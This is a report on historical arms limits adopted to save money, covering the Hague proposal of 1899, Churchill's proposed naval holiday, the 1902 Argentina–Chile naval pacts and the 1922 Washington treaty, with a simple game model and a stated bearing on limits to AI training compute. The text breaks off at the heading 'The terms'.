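# Arms Limits Agreed to Save Money, How Long They Lasted, and What This Means for Limits on AI Computing

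## How the wish to save money can produce an arms limit, and how it might end one

An arms limit is an agreement between rival states to cap some kind of weapon. One reason states agree to such limits is to save money, since a government may not want to pay for a competition that leaves it no safer than before. The best-known example is the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which limited the great powers' largest warships. The same reasoning now comes up for artificial intelligence (AI), because a limit on the computing power used to train AI models would also restrain an expensive competition. However, private companies pay for most of the AI competition, and they expect to earn the money back.

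Arms limits of any kind are uncommon. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, or about 2.2 percent of world output. With so much money to save, it is odd that states seldom agree to limits. When they do agree, the limit may or may not outlast the wish to save money that produced it.

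### What a cap can save

A quantitative cap is an agreed limit on how many weapons, how much tonnage or how much of some input each party may have or use. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre distinguish treaties that let states keep producing a weapon in limited numbers from outright bans and from treaties meant to stop a technology from spreading. The budgetary motive is a government's wish to spend less public money than unrestrained competition would require. A rich government that would rather cut taxes also has this motive.

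Avoided cost is what a party would have spent without the cap, minus what it spent under it. Suppose a state plans ten battleships at £8 million each and then signs a treaty that allows it four. It spends £32 million instead of £80 million, so the avoided cost is £48 million. If it then spends £20 million on cruisers it would not have ordered without the treaty, the avoided cost drops to £28 million. This is a real concern because, according to Coe and Vaynman, the great powers spent less on large warships between the world wars but continued other forms of arming.

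A ceiling of four ships is binding for a state that would otherwise have built ten, while a ceiling of twelve would be slack and save nothing. The same ceiling can be binding for one party and slack for another, and this can change as a party's plans change. In practice, nobody can observe how many ships a state would have built without the limit. A government has reasons to announce a bigger programme than it means to pay for, since a rival may offer more to stop it, so money already voted and hulls already begun are better evidence than announcements.

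A cap's durability is how long the parties observe and renew it after agreeing to it. Durability alone is little evidence of savings, because a cap that nobody wants to exceed can last indefinitely without saving any money.

### Where saving stands among the aims of arms control

The standard account of why enemies limit their weapons comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to reduce the damage if war comes anyway, and to lower the cost of preparing for it. Michael Krepon's *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) quotes their wording of the third aim as "minimizing the costs and risks of the arms competition". Vaynman quotes a definition from the same book that includes political as well as economic costs, so they meant more than public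 money.

Other theorists of the time agreed that saving money mattered, but mostly ranked it low. Hedley Bull, a founder of the field alongside Schelling and Halperin, wanted arms control to release economic resources that armaments would otherwise waste, but most analysts put preventing war first, according to Larsen and Wirtz (2009) in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn also counted cheaper defence as an aim but ranked it below others, according to the Stimson Center. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) sorts the purposes of negotiations into disarmament, stability and advantage, with no separate category for saving money.

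The aims of preventing war and saving money can also conflict. Larsen and Wirtz point out that states might agree to *increase* some armaments if doing so made a crisis less likely to turn into war. Such an agreement could succeed in preventing war and still cost its parties more.

### Two states that would both rather not pay

This report uses its own illustrative model, which is simpler than any in the published literature. Every year, two states each choose to build weapons or hold. Building has a cost *c*, which reflects both the price of the weapons and how much the government minds the expense. If one state builds while the other holds, the builder gains an advantage worth *a* and its rival loses *a*. If both build, the advantages cancel and each is worse off by *c*. Each state values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff this year, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is closer to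 1 for governments that think further ahead.

In a single year, if the rival holds back, a state gains *a* − *c* by building and nothing by holding back. If the rival builds, the state loses *c* by building and *a* by holding back. So whenever *a* is larger than *c*, each state does better by building, whatever the other does, and both end up spending *c* for no advantage. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) recounts that scholars have seen the same structure in arms levels, and that theorists of cooperation observed that states facing the problem repeatedly may be able to sustain restraint by making their own conduct depend on the other's.

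Now let the game repeat, and let each state hold for as long as the other has held, and build every year once the other has built. A cheat gains *a* − *c* once. From the next year on it pays *c* annually in the race that follows. The total is

*a* − *c* − (δ*c* + δ²*c* + δ³*c* + …) = *a* − *c*/(1 − δ).

Holding brings zero. Cheating therefore fails to pay, and restraint holds, only if

*a* ≤ *c*/(1 − δ).

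With *a* = 10, *c* = 3 and δ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 15. A side that cheats gains 7 in the first year but loses 12 in present value over later years, so restraint holds. If *c* is 1 instead, the right-hand side falls to 5. The cheat then gains 9 in the first year and loses only 4 in present value later, so restraint fails.

Perhaps surprisingly, a cheap arms race is harder to stop than an expensive one, because neither state fears having to run it. But once *c* passes 10, neither state would build even without an agreement, so a cap would change nothing. With these values for *a* and δ, the wish to save money can therefore sustain a useful cap only when *c* lies between 2 and 10. Since the inequality has to hold for each party separately, whether a cap lasts depends on the party that minds the expense least.

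The cap can also fail while both governments want to save as much as ever, so the end of a cap does not by itself show that either stopped wanting to save. With *c* still at 3, the inequality no longer holds if the edge from building alone rises above 15, or if δ drops below 0.7 because a government has started to expect war within a few years.

The model leaves out a good deal, most importantly the time a rival needs to notice cheating. Suppose a cheat goes unseen for two years instead of one. The cheater then collects 7 twice before the race begins and, with the original numbers, comes out 3 ahead, so a restraint that looked comfortable collapses. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of races in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries that did not end in war, adds deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, and problems of interpretation and control to the list of complications.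 The model also assumes that a late starter catches up immediately, that money saved on one weapon does not go to another, and that the two sides never quarrel over who gets the larger share. Finally, it assumes that what they build earns no income and does not endanger its builder, which fits battleships fairly well but large AI models poorly.

Some of this fits the findings of *Working with the Adversary*, a study by the American research organisation CNA of three Cold War episodes. It concludes that cooperation to reduce nuclear risk was more likely to develop and last where policymakers' time horizons were long, cheating was hard to conceal and neither side thought relative gains mattered. These conditions correspond roughly to a high δ, quick detection and a small *a*. But the episodes concerned nuclear danger, so they cannot show whether saving money has the same effect.

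A more basic objection is that rivals may not want the same things. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States seeks stability while its rivals work against it, and that these opposed objectives make meaningful arms control impossible. Coe and Vaynman answer a related objection. They argue that even a government that believes in superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so ambition alone does not explain why states turn down a saving.

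### Why a saving may not be enough

States usually blame the lack of agreements on the fear of secret cheating, yet a state could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect it. Coe and Vaynman argue that states don't do this because whatever shows that a state is complying may also show where it is weak.

In their model one state may arm, and the other may respond with an arms race, sanctions, strikes or war. All of this is wasteful, so a deal would leave a surplus to share. Call that surplus *S*. Let *k* be the cost of one round of effort to arm, λ the chance that the effort succeeds, τ the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *G* what a successful cheat gains compared with being caught. In slightly simplified notation, a deal without inspections is possible only if

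δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward for complying, weighted by the chance that a cheat will lose it, and the right side is the temptation. The cost of arming helps here much as *c* does in the two-state model. But even a large saving may not outweigh the temptation if τ is small, meaning the rival can see very little from outside.

The state can then open itself to inspection, which raises τ but may also give the inspecting side an advantage in a war or a race. If the inspecting side needs more openness than the inspected side can safely allow, no agreement is possible, however much money it would save. In the model, if exposure carried no danger, the two sides would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman judge the cost of inspection negligible beside the cost of arming, so it is not the obstacle. They report that their main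 results hold when both sides can arm.

Between the world wars, the major powers limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) but not air or land forces. Capital ships took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could follow their construction through spies and newspapers. Limits on air and land forces would have needed inspectors, because aircraft factories and trained men could pass quickly from civilian to military use. Britain resisted inspection partly because its own stocks were low. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that an investigation might reveal that supplies had sunk to a dangerous level, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know.

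Later missile talks suggest that cleverly designed inspections can sometimes overcome the obstacle. In the 1980s the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after American officials devised narrower inspections, including a sensor at one Soviet factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

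The three settings Coe and Vaynman chose vary widely, and their arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming over the past two centuries, but that does not prove that exposure was the decisive obstacle everywhere else. They also acknowledge that their model does not cover bargains in which states make a military limit easier to check by restricting the civilian equivalent too, as if the powers of the 1920s had banned all motor vehicles to limit armies. Such bargains would burden the civilian economy. This gap matters for AI because private industry and research organisations do most AI development, as Lamberth and Scharre note, so a limit on AI would be hard to confine to the military.

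### Does a cap last only while its parties want to save?

If the parties wanted to save money and could monitor each other well enough to sign a cap, one view is that the cap will end when the wish to save does. The two-state model predicts this, with everything else held constant. As *c* falls, because a government has grown richer or more willing to borrow for arms, the threat of an arms race does less to deter that government from breaking the cap. On this view, the cap depends on the influence of each party's finance ministry, and would end if one of them lost it.

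Saving money, however, may only start a limit, and something else may keep it going. The parties may come to value knowing what the other side will have, or find that leaving a treaty has drawbacks. They may also have had larger purposes from the beginning. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control to prevent war between them and to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Such a motive could last even when governments have plenty of money. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, credits the progress of the Gorbachev years mostly to changes inside the Soviet Union that affected all of its foreign policy. If he is right, political relations could start or end a limit, with the budget playing a minor part.

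The wish to save money may produce only slack caps, which change little. Governments that want to save will often have cut their programmes already, so a treaty only formalises what they were going to do anyway. *Information and International Agreements* (2010) describes "shallow" agreements of this type, in which violations are rare because states promise only what they would have done without the agreement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with their treaties but doubt that this is much evidence of cooperation. Lamberth and Scharre's survey of weapons treaties similarly finds that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. A slack cap may still be useful as insurance, because a state that has stopped building may be able to stay stopped only because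 it knows that its rival has stopped too.

Building plans from before the agreement are the best evidence of whether a cap constrained the parties. If a legislature had funded warships and shipyards had begun the hulls, and the parties then cancelled them, the cap was binding. A rush to build the limited weapon after the cap lapses also suggests that it was binding, although a new threat could cause the same rush.

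If parties renewed a cap after their finances recovered, and it still stopped them from building weapons they wanted, something other than the wish to save must have helped sustain it. If a cap collapsed while a party was still short of money, the wish to save was not enough to hold it. What ministers said to each other at renewal is better evidence of their motives than their public speeches, because saving money is always a popular reason to give.

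If money becomes less tight and the threat grows in the same few years, it is hard to tell which ended the cap. A government that feels threatened is also less reluctant to spend, so *c* falls as *a* rises, and either change would explain the end of the cap. Dates can sometimes separate the two causes, if the government raised its other military spending well before any new threat appeared. The behaviour of the other parties can also help. If a state with less money faced the same threat and tried to keep the limit, that is good evidence that the parties disagreed because of money.

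## Before 1914: two proposals that failed and one treaty that held for five years

Before the First World War, several governments proposed arms limits because they wanted to spend less on weapons. Russia called for a general freeze in 1898, and Britain offered Germany a pause in battleship building in 1912 and again in 1913, but neither got an agreement. Argentina and Chile agreed to a limit in 1902 and kept to it for about five years. All these governments complained about the cost of arms, so that complaint cannot explain why only Argentina and Chile reached an agreement.

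### The Tsar's freeze

Early in 1898 Russia's war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, learned that Austria-Hungary was about to buy quick-firing field guns. These had a mechanism that absorbed the recoil, so the crew did not have to drag the gun back and aim it again after each shot. Russia had recently paid for new infantry rifles. Kuropatkin suggested that Russia and Austria-Hungary agree not to adopt the new gun for ten years.

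The finance minister, Sergei Witte, wanted to save money but disliked the plan. In his memoirs, he says he warned that an offer to Austria alone would reveal Russia's money troubles when it depended on foreign lenders, and that he preferred an appeal to all the powers. The memoirs tend to flatter him, so his exact role is uncertain. His worry resembles the one Coe and Vaynman describe about inspections, since even asking for a limit can show rivals where a state is weak. On 24 August 1898 the foreign minister gave diplomats in St Petersburg Tsar Nicholas II's proposal for a conference on armaments.

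Delegates from 26 governments met at The Hague from 18 May to 29 July 1899. Russia asked them not to increase their peacetime armies or military budgets for five years, or their naval budgets for three. The German military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, answered that the German people were growing richer and were not overburdened by taxes. He added that troop numbers were a poor measure of strength, because a country that froze the size of its army would fall behind a neighbour that built railways towards the frontier, even if neither broke the agreement.

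Some also suspected that the freeze would suit Russia best. Lacoste points out in *Chile y Argentina al borde de la guerra (1881-1902)* that Russia had the largest population and so did better in a contest with few modern weapons, while the industrial countries did better in a race for equipment. France would not limit its arms while Germany held Alsace and Lorraine. All the military experts at the conference except the Russian rejected the proposal. The delegates then declared lighter military burdens "extremely desirable" and asked their governments to study the question. Lacoste calls the conference a complete failure, which is fair for armaments but too harsh overall, because it set up a permanent court of arbitration.

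Russia soon bought quick-firing guns of its own. It had wanted to save money, but not on everything, and in the same year as the Tsar's appeal Witte released 90 million roubles for extra warships. A freeze also needed the consent of Germany, which could afford to keep arming.

### Churchill's building holiday

Ten years later Germany did feel the strain. Since 1898 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the navy office, had been building a battle fleet under laws that fixed the number of ships and the age at which to replace them, so that parliament could not cut the programme from year to year. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten heavy guns and made older battleships obsolete, and the price of each new German battleship rose by about half. The imperial government struggled to pay because the German states kept the taxes on income and property for themselves, which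 left it mainly with customs duties, consumption taxes and borrowing. In 1909 the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, asked for about 500 million marks a year in new taxes, including a wider inheritance tax. Conservative landowners and the Catholic Centre party voted down the inheritance tax, and Bülow resigned.

Britain had a tax crisis in the same year, when the House of Lords rejected a budget that raised taxes on the rich to pay for battleships and old-age pensions. But the government got the budget passed in 1910, after an election, and could go on raising direct taxes.

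Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, first proposed a pause in shipbuilding to the House of Commons in March 1912. He expected Germany to begin three capital ships in 1913 and Britain five. If both countries started none that year, he argued, Germany would eliminate five future British ships by giving up three of its own, which was more than it could hope to sink in a battle. He repeated the idea in 1913. In a speech at Manchester that October, he said that if Germany delayed its next two ships by twelve months, Britain would delay its next four. By his figures, Germany would save nearly £6 million over three years and Britain nearly £12 million, and their relative strength would stay the same.

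Part of the German government wanted savings too. The treasury secretary, Adolf Wermuth, resigned in March 1912 rather than accept new arms bills without new taxes to cover them, and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped to slow the naval programme. Germany still declined, partly because Churchill's promise to keep relative strength unchanged meant that Germany would stay behind. Tirpitz did not want to reopen the navy laws, and he feared that German shipyards, which had fewer merchant and foreign orders than British yards, would have to dismiss skilled men during an empty year. Other countries were also building, and a holiday for two would not bind them. Bethmann Hollweg wanted a political concession in return, but in February 1912 Britain had refused Germany's request to promise neutrality in a continental war. The Kaiser replied privately to Churchill's first offer that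 such arrangements were possible only between allies.

The race eased without an agreement. Germany started fewer battleships each year after 1911 than it had in the years before, and in February 1913 Tirpitz told a committee of parliament that he could accept a British lead of sixteen to ten. The money did not go back to taxpayers. In 1913 Germany voted a large increase in its army and paid for it partly with a one-off levy on wealth of about a billion marks. It could have afforded more ships, but it was more worried about France and Russia. By then a building holiday would have required less of Germany because it was already building fewer ships, but Tirpitz would still have had to give up his navy law.

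### Argentina and Chile: the border and the ships

The South American case centred on a dispute over land. In 1881 Argentina and Chile agreed to divide the south of the continent along the Andes, and a protocol of 1893 fixed the border on the highest peaks that divide the waters. South of the fortieth parallel, however, the highest peaks and the watershed are in places more than 100 kilometres apart. Argentina insisted that the border follow the peaks, which could have given it ports on the Pacific, while Chile insisted on the watershed, which would have put some Argentine towns in Chile. The two countries also disagreed over the Puna de Atacama, a high desert, as a result of Chile's victory over Peru and Bolivia in the war of 1879–1883.

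Both governments bought arms in Europe to negotiate from strength, according to *Adalides de la “paz armada” en Sudamérica* (Reyes 2026), a study of Argentine agitation for armament in those years. They came close to war in September 1898 and again in December 1901. The Argentine presidents of the time and their senior allies were not enthusiastic about an armed peace, but they faced pressure from a public that had begun to collect money for warships and from *La Prensa*, the country's biggest newspaper, which attacked every sign of softness.

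In the mid-1890s Chile had the stronger navy. Argentina matched it by 1898, mainly by buying four armoured cruisers (large warships, faster and more lightly protected than battleships) from an Italian yard. President Julio Roca said in 1900 that for every ship Chile bought, Argentina would buy two. The next year Argentina ordered two more cruisers, and Chile's cabinet resolved to buy ships "at any price". In January 1902 Chile's congress passed secret laws that allowed the government to spend £3 million on ships, and a month later Chile signed contracts in Britain for two battleships of 11,800 tons each. Argentina considered buying two of 16,000 tons in reply.

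Lacoste puts the Chilean and Argentine navies at about 100,000 tons each in 1900, or 33 kilograms per Chilean and 22 per Argentine, compared with 26 per Briton. These totals look too high, since his own count of the battleships and cruisers in service in May 1902 is about 43,000 tons for Chile and 39,000 for Argentina. Even so, these were very large fleets for countries of 3 million and 4.5 million people.

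The burden on the two treasuries is harder to state exactly, because both countries had used paper money of unsteady value. Chile's government took in roughly £8 million to £10 million a year, so the £3 million of January 1902 was about a third of a year's revenue. The former Argentine president Carlos Pellegrini estimated in 1901 that his country had spent 100 million pesos on arms. That was a little under £9 million if he meant paper pesos, or nearly £20 million if he meant gold ones. Argentina's revenue was perhaps £13 million a year, so it had spent roughly eight to eighteen months' income.

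### Why they stopped in 1902 and not in 1898

Chile ran short of money well before the treaty. According to Garay (2012), *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)*, European lenders turned away Chile's finance minister in 1898. He borrowed £400,000 from a bank with business in Chile's nitrate region and presented the loan as domestic to avoid further damage to the country's credit. Garay adds that Chile drew on its gold reserve to order the two battleships, though he dates that order to 1898. Despite the shortage, Chile kept buying warships for another four years.

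One reason is that Argentina could still pay. Reyes describes a domestic loan that the Argentine government hurried through in 1898 to buy two armoured ships, just as a severe economic crisis was starting in Chile. A government that expects its rival to run out of money first has little reason to offer a truce, which fits the two-state model.

By early 1902 both countries were in financial difficulty, and lenders treated them as one problem. The London bank Barings, which had nearly collapsed in 1890 over its Argentine loans, was strong in Buenos Aires, and Rothschild was equally strong in Santiago. According to Garay, the two houses entered the negotiations in March 1902 and pressed the British government to stop the ship purchases because they feared both countries would default. Lacoste gives more weight to British investors in South American railways, who stood to lose from a war, and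 to local politicians such as the former Argentine president Bartolomé Mitre, who argued against the war party. These accounts are compatible. President Roca and the American envoy in Buenos Aires both attributed the end of the race to exhausted credit.

Each government could suspect the other of stopping only until its next loan came through. By refusing loans to both governments, the creditors removed most of that worry, which neither government could do for itself. They also made the race impossible for a time, whatever either side preferred. It is therefore hard to say how much of the saving the governments chose and how much the banks forced on them.

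But the land question mattered too. Argentina and Chile had accepted Britain as arbitrator of their southern border in 1896, and a commission with an American member had settled the Puna de Atacama in 1899, so by 1902 they were waiting for only one more award. Britain was mediator, arbitrator, builder of Chile's battleships and home of the main creditors, which gave it unusual influence for an outside power. Neither Russia in 1899 nor Churchill had such an outsider to press the other powers.

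### The terms, and where the ships went

Chile and Argentina signed the Pacts of May in Santiago on 28 May 1902. One was a convention on naval armaments, later published in English as the *Convention between Chile and the Argentine Republic* (1907). Both sides gave up the ships they had under construction and agreed to make their fleets roughly equal within a year. For five years neither would add to its navy without giving the other eighteen months' notice. The limit did not cover coastal defences. Britain and the United States had limited their warships on the Great Lakes in 1817, though Lacoste calls the 1902 convention the first arms limitation agreement in history.

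Eighteen months was also the time in which the British yards had promised to finish Chile's battleships, so a government that received notice could order its own ship that week and have it at about the same time as its rival. Secret cheating would have been difficult because both countries bought their large warships from foreign yards. The obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe, the danger of letting inspectors in, therefore hardly arose.

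The cap clearly constrained both countries, because each gave up ships that its congress had funded and shipyards were already building. Chile gave up 23,600 tons under construction and Argentina 15,400. Argentina's two 16,000-ton battleships are weaker evidence, since it may never have placed a firm order for them.

Chilean critics later complained that the terms favored Argentina. Garay agrees that they left Argentina superior at sea, whereas Lacoste writes of a principle of equivalence. Some critics thought Chile should have kept the new battleships and given up several older cruisers, but Garay doubts that Argentina would have accepted that. In return, Argentina promised in another of the pacts to stay out of Chile's affairs on the Pacific coast, which let Chile settle with Peru and Bolivia without fear of an Argentine attack. Churchill had no comparable concession to offer Germany, and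 the British had already refused the one it wanted.

A further *Agreement concluded and signed between the Argentine Republic and Chile* of 9 January 1903 put the convention into effect. Chile removed most of the guns from one battleship, and Argentina did the same with two cruisers. Both countries left the main guns in place, partly because Argentina had no crane that could lift out the turrets. Selling the unfinished ships took longer. A Chilean newspaper reported in November 1903 that the Argentine navy minister would not hand over Argentina's cruisers until Chile had sold its battleships.

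The ships found buyers because Russia and Japan were close to war. Japan bought the two Argentine cruisers, renamed them *Kasuga* and *Nisshin*, and used them against Russia in 1904. Britain bought the Chilean battleships in December 1903 for about £2.4 million, largely to keep them out of Russian hands, and renamed them HMS *Swiftsure* and HMS *Triumph*. Argentina and Chile were lucky, because in a calmer year they might have been left with half-finished ships that nobody wanted, and they would have saved less money. Since the ships were sold and not scrapped, the number of heavy warships in the world did not fall.

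### Three explanations for the end

The limit held for the full five years, despite fears in the Chilean press that Argentina would take advantage. A bigger and more expensive race followed. Brazil's congress passed a large naval programme in December 1904 and authorised about £4.2 million for it a year later, while high demand for coffee and rubber was filling the treasury. Brazil's navy had fallen far behind those of its neighbours. In 1905 sailors from a German gunboat, the *Panther*, went ashore in a Brazilian port to seize deserters, and Brazil could do nothing about it. The navy first ordered small battleships. After *Dreadnought* appeared, Brazil scrapped them while they were still being built and ordered larger ones, becoming the third country with dreadnoughts under construction.

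Argentina ordered two dreadnoughts in 1910, at about £2.2 million each, and Chile ordered two soon afterwards. By then, money was easier to obtain than in 1902, a third state was building warships, and the treaty's term had run out.

*Money.* The new race could not have happened without better finances, but they do not seem to have started it. Argentina's exports were growing fast by the middle of the decade and lenders had come back, yet it did not order large ships against Chile. It announced new battleships in 1906 in reply to Brazil. The best evidence that money was a cause comes from Brazil, which had never signed the treaty and used income from coffee and rubber to buy the ships that alarmed Argentina. In 1908 the followers of Mitre and Roca, who still favored saving, refused the funds that the foreign minister, Estanislao Zeballos, wanted for arms against Brazil, which may be why Argentina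 did not order its battleships until 1910.

*The third state.* The evidence is strongest here. According to Garay, Argentina's congress denounced the limit in 1908 in order to rearm against Brazil, and President José Figueroa Alcorta said that year that Argentina could not let another South American country get ahead of it at sea. The dates also fit, since Argentina's response followed Brazil's programme at each step. The two parties had considered only each other when they agreed to the limit in 1902. Once Brazil began to build, Argentina stood to lose more by holding back, however it felt about the expense.

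Brazil stayed outside only partly by choice. In 1908 Chile proposed a treaty to Argentina with a defensive alliance and a new naval limit, but Argentina refused because it did not want Brazil included. In 1911 the Brazilian foreign minister, the Baron of Rio Branco, suggested bringing Chile into a balance between Brazil and Argentina. The Argentine envoy refused, saying it would offend Peru. In Garay's view, Argentina had liked limits when they confirmed its lead over Chile but liked them less when they meant equality with others.

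The expiry of the five-year term explains little by itself about why the limit ended. Argentina could have left at any time by giving eighteen months' notice, so the expiry only spared it from giving notice. Accounts differ on when the limit ended. Five years from the signature was May 1907, but Garay puts Argentina's denunciation in 1908, and others say the two governments cancelled the last months early. The five years may have been counted from the agreement of January 1903. A fixed term does give each party a date on which it must decide again, and by 1906 Chilean newspapers expected Argentina to use that date to leave. If nobody had been building warships in 1907, the parties could have renewed easily, as Chile's offer of the following year suggests.

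After that, money ran short again, but no treaty followed. In March 1911 Argentina and Brazil informally promised that neither would acquire a third dreadnought, but that September a British yard began one for Brazil. In December 1913, with its economy slowing, Brazil sold the unfinished ship to the Ottoman Empire. Chile, meanwhile, could not raise the loan for its own second dreadnought. Its customs revenue had fallen, as had the price of nitrate, its main export. On 9 July 1914 the Chilean foreign ministry told its envoy in Rio de Janeiro that the cabinet wanted to limit each of the three countries to one dreadnought, citing the difficult finances of all three. Brazil already had two in service and Argentina had two nearly finished, so each would have had to give up a ship it had paid for, while Chile would have given up one it could not afford. By October the Brazilian foreign minister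 had not replied.

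## The Washington naval treaty of 1922

On 6 February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that capped their capital ships and stopped most new building of them for ten years. According to the preamble, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the parties wanted to help keep the peace and "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". Unlike Argentina and Chile in 1902, these governments could still raise money for ships, so bankers did not force them to stop. The bargain was mainly between the United States, Britain and Japan, because the First World War had left France and Italy too weak at sea to compete.

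### Three navies building against each other

In 1916 Congress approved sixteen battleships and battlecruisers, and President Woodrow Wilson kept the programme going after the war, telling Americans they must either join the League of Nations or arm for a harsher world. Japan's navy was working towards an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, none more than eight years old. Britain had the largest fleet, but it had begun no new capital ships since the Armistice. Leopold Amery, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said that Britain had in effect given the world an example of a complete naval holiday, according to Hansard (1922), Parliament's official record.

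The United States and Japan did not follow Britain in stopping. In March 1921 a minister told the Commons that, if building continued, the United States would have eighteen capital ships built using the lessons of the war in 1924, Japan eight and Britain one (Hansard, 1921). That year Britain put four new capital ships into its estimates, so its attempt to stop alone had lasted less than three years.

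### Japan

Japan's naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to about 484 million in 1921, according to the historian John H. Maurer in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Part of the rise was inflation, but by 1921 the navy took almost a third of the national budget. The economy shrank by an estimated 8 per cent or more that year, and the government hoped for loans from Wall Street even as it built warships to compete with the United States.

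Taxes could not fill the gap because revenue had levelled off after a financial panic. Japan was also paying for troops in Siberia, where it had intervened in the Russian civil war. From 1919 the government offered war bonds to the public eleven times, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Finance minister Takahashi Korekiyo, who became prime minister in November 1921, wanted to move money from the armed services to infrastructure and education.

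Even the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who had designed the eight-eight plan and won the money for it, doubted that Japan could afford it. He complained that national wealth had not grown in proportion to naval spending and that he was at his "wit's end". When he heard of the American invitation to a conference, he said there was "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet" and that he wanted to scrap the plan when he could (Costlow, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, 2022). Katō could hardly announce this on his own, because it would have angered his officers and shown the Americans that they had already won. Witte had similarly feared that an offer to Austria would expose Russia's finances.

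### Britain

Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, a fall it did not match until 2020. The war had left it paying about £1 million a day in interest on its debts, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. In 1919 the cabinet had told the armed services to budget on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. This instruction, which became known as the Ten Year Rule, helped those in government and Parliament who wanted to cut the navy's shipbuilding and crews.

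The rule did not settle what to do about the United States. British leaders did not expect to fight the Americans soon, but they were used to having the strongest navy in the world. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, said he would pawn his shirt sooner than let America dominate the seas. Yet in December 1920 he told colleagues that entering a building race with the United States would be the biggest decision since 1914, and conceivably bigger than the one made then. He doubted Britain could match American resources. He also feared that the Americans would retaliate by demanding harsh terms on Britain's war debt, and that a race might end in war, as the one with Germany had.

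The press also pushed for spending cuts. Lord Northcliffe and his brother Lord Rothermere owned newspapers that would normally have backed a larger navy, but in 1921 they campaigned against "squandermania". Rothermere told readers the choice was "solvency or downfall". Lloyd George tried to bring him into the government by offering him charge of the Admiralty. When Rothermere refused, the prime minister gave the post to Lord Lee with orders to cut spending. Lloyd George also set up a committee under Sir Eric Geddes to find savings across the government.

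### The United States

The United States could best afford to keep building warships. In March 1920 its naval estimates came to about £112 million at the exchange rate of the day, £28 million more than Britain's, according to Hansard (1920). But the United States was in a slump too, and many voters saw no reason to pay for battleships in peacetime.

Senator William Borah of Idaho introduced a resolution asking the president to invite Britain and Japan to agree to substantial cuts in naval spending and building. In *William E. Borah on the Necessity for Naval Disarmament*, Borah (1921) argued that business could not revive until taxes fell, and that taxes could not fall until the government spent less on arms. He added that the victors had disarmed Germany, which freed it to put its labour into industry, while they taxed themselves to build warships.

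Borah had other reasons as well. The historian Roger Dingman, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, says that the senator feared a heavily armed separate peace with Germany and entanglement with the League. Borah had fought Wilson over the League, and he wanted to prove that the United States could stay out of it without arming.

President Warren Harding had called for "a big navy" before taking office and still wanted the six battlecruisers in the 1916 programme. He resisted Borah at first, then gave way when Congress passed a modified resolution by a large majority. He also saw that if the other powers refused a generous offer at a conference, he could blame them and go back to Congress for the ships. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who dined with him while officials were drafting the proposal, did not believe for a moment that Britain or Japan would accept it. A month before the conference,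 Harding told a friendly journalist that if sweet talk failed and it came to a race, "then the United States is going to go to it."

Of the three governments, the American one had the weakest wish to save money, and that wish came mostly from Congress. But a cap needs the consent of the party least concerned about the expense, and Congress cared a good deal about it.

### Hughes's offer

The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. Harding said that if finer feelings did not urge a reduction in arms, "the cold, hard facts of excessive cost" would. The secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, then read the delegates the Tsar's appeal of 1898 and the resulting resolutions. He said that the time for general resolutions had passed, and surprised the delegates with a list of ships.

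Hughes proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan abandon their building programmes, scrap many older ships and begin no capital ships for at least ten years. Fleet sizes would follow existing strength, counting ships under construction, which gave Japan three tons for every five American or British tons. Churchill's offers to Germany in 1912 and 1913 had also been based on relative strength, but they would have kept Britain ahead. Hughes offered Britain parity even though the United States could have outbuilt it.

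The table gives the tonnage that Hughes named in his proposal, as printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). The last column shows what each power finally gave up, according to Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

| | New ships to stop | Older ships to scrap | Total tons proposed | Tons given up in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 | 771,000 |
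| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 | 415,000 |

Japan would also cancel eight planned ships for which it had not yet gathered material. The final figures changed mainly because Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship. If Japan kept it, the Americans wanted two more new ships, and Britain, whose only new ship was HMS *Hood*, then had to build two to keep the agreed ratio, according to Hansard (1922).

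### The terms

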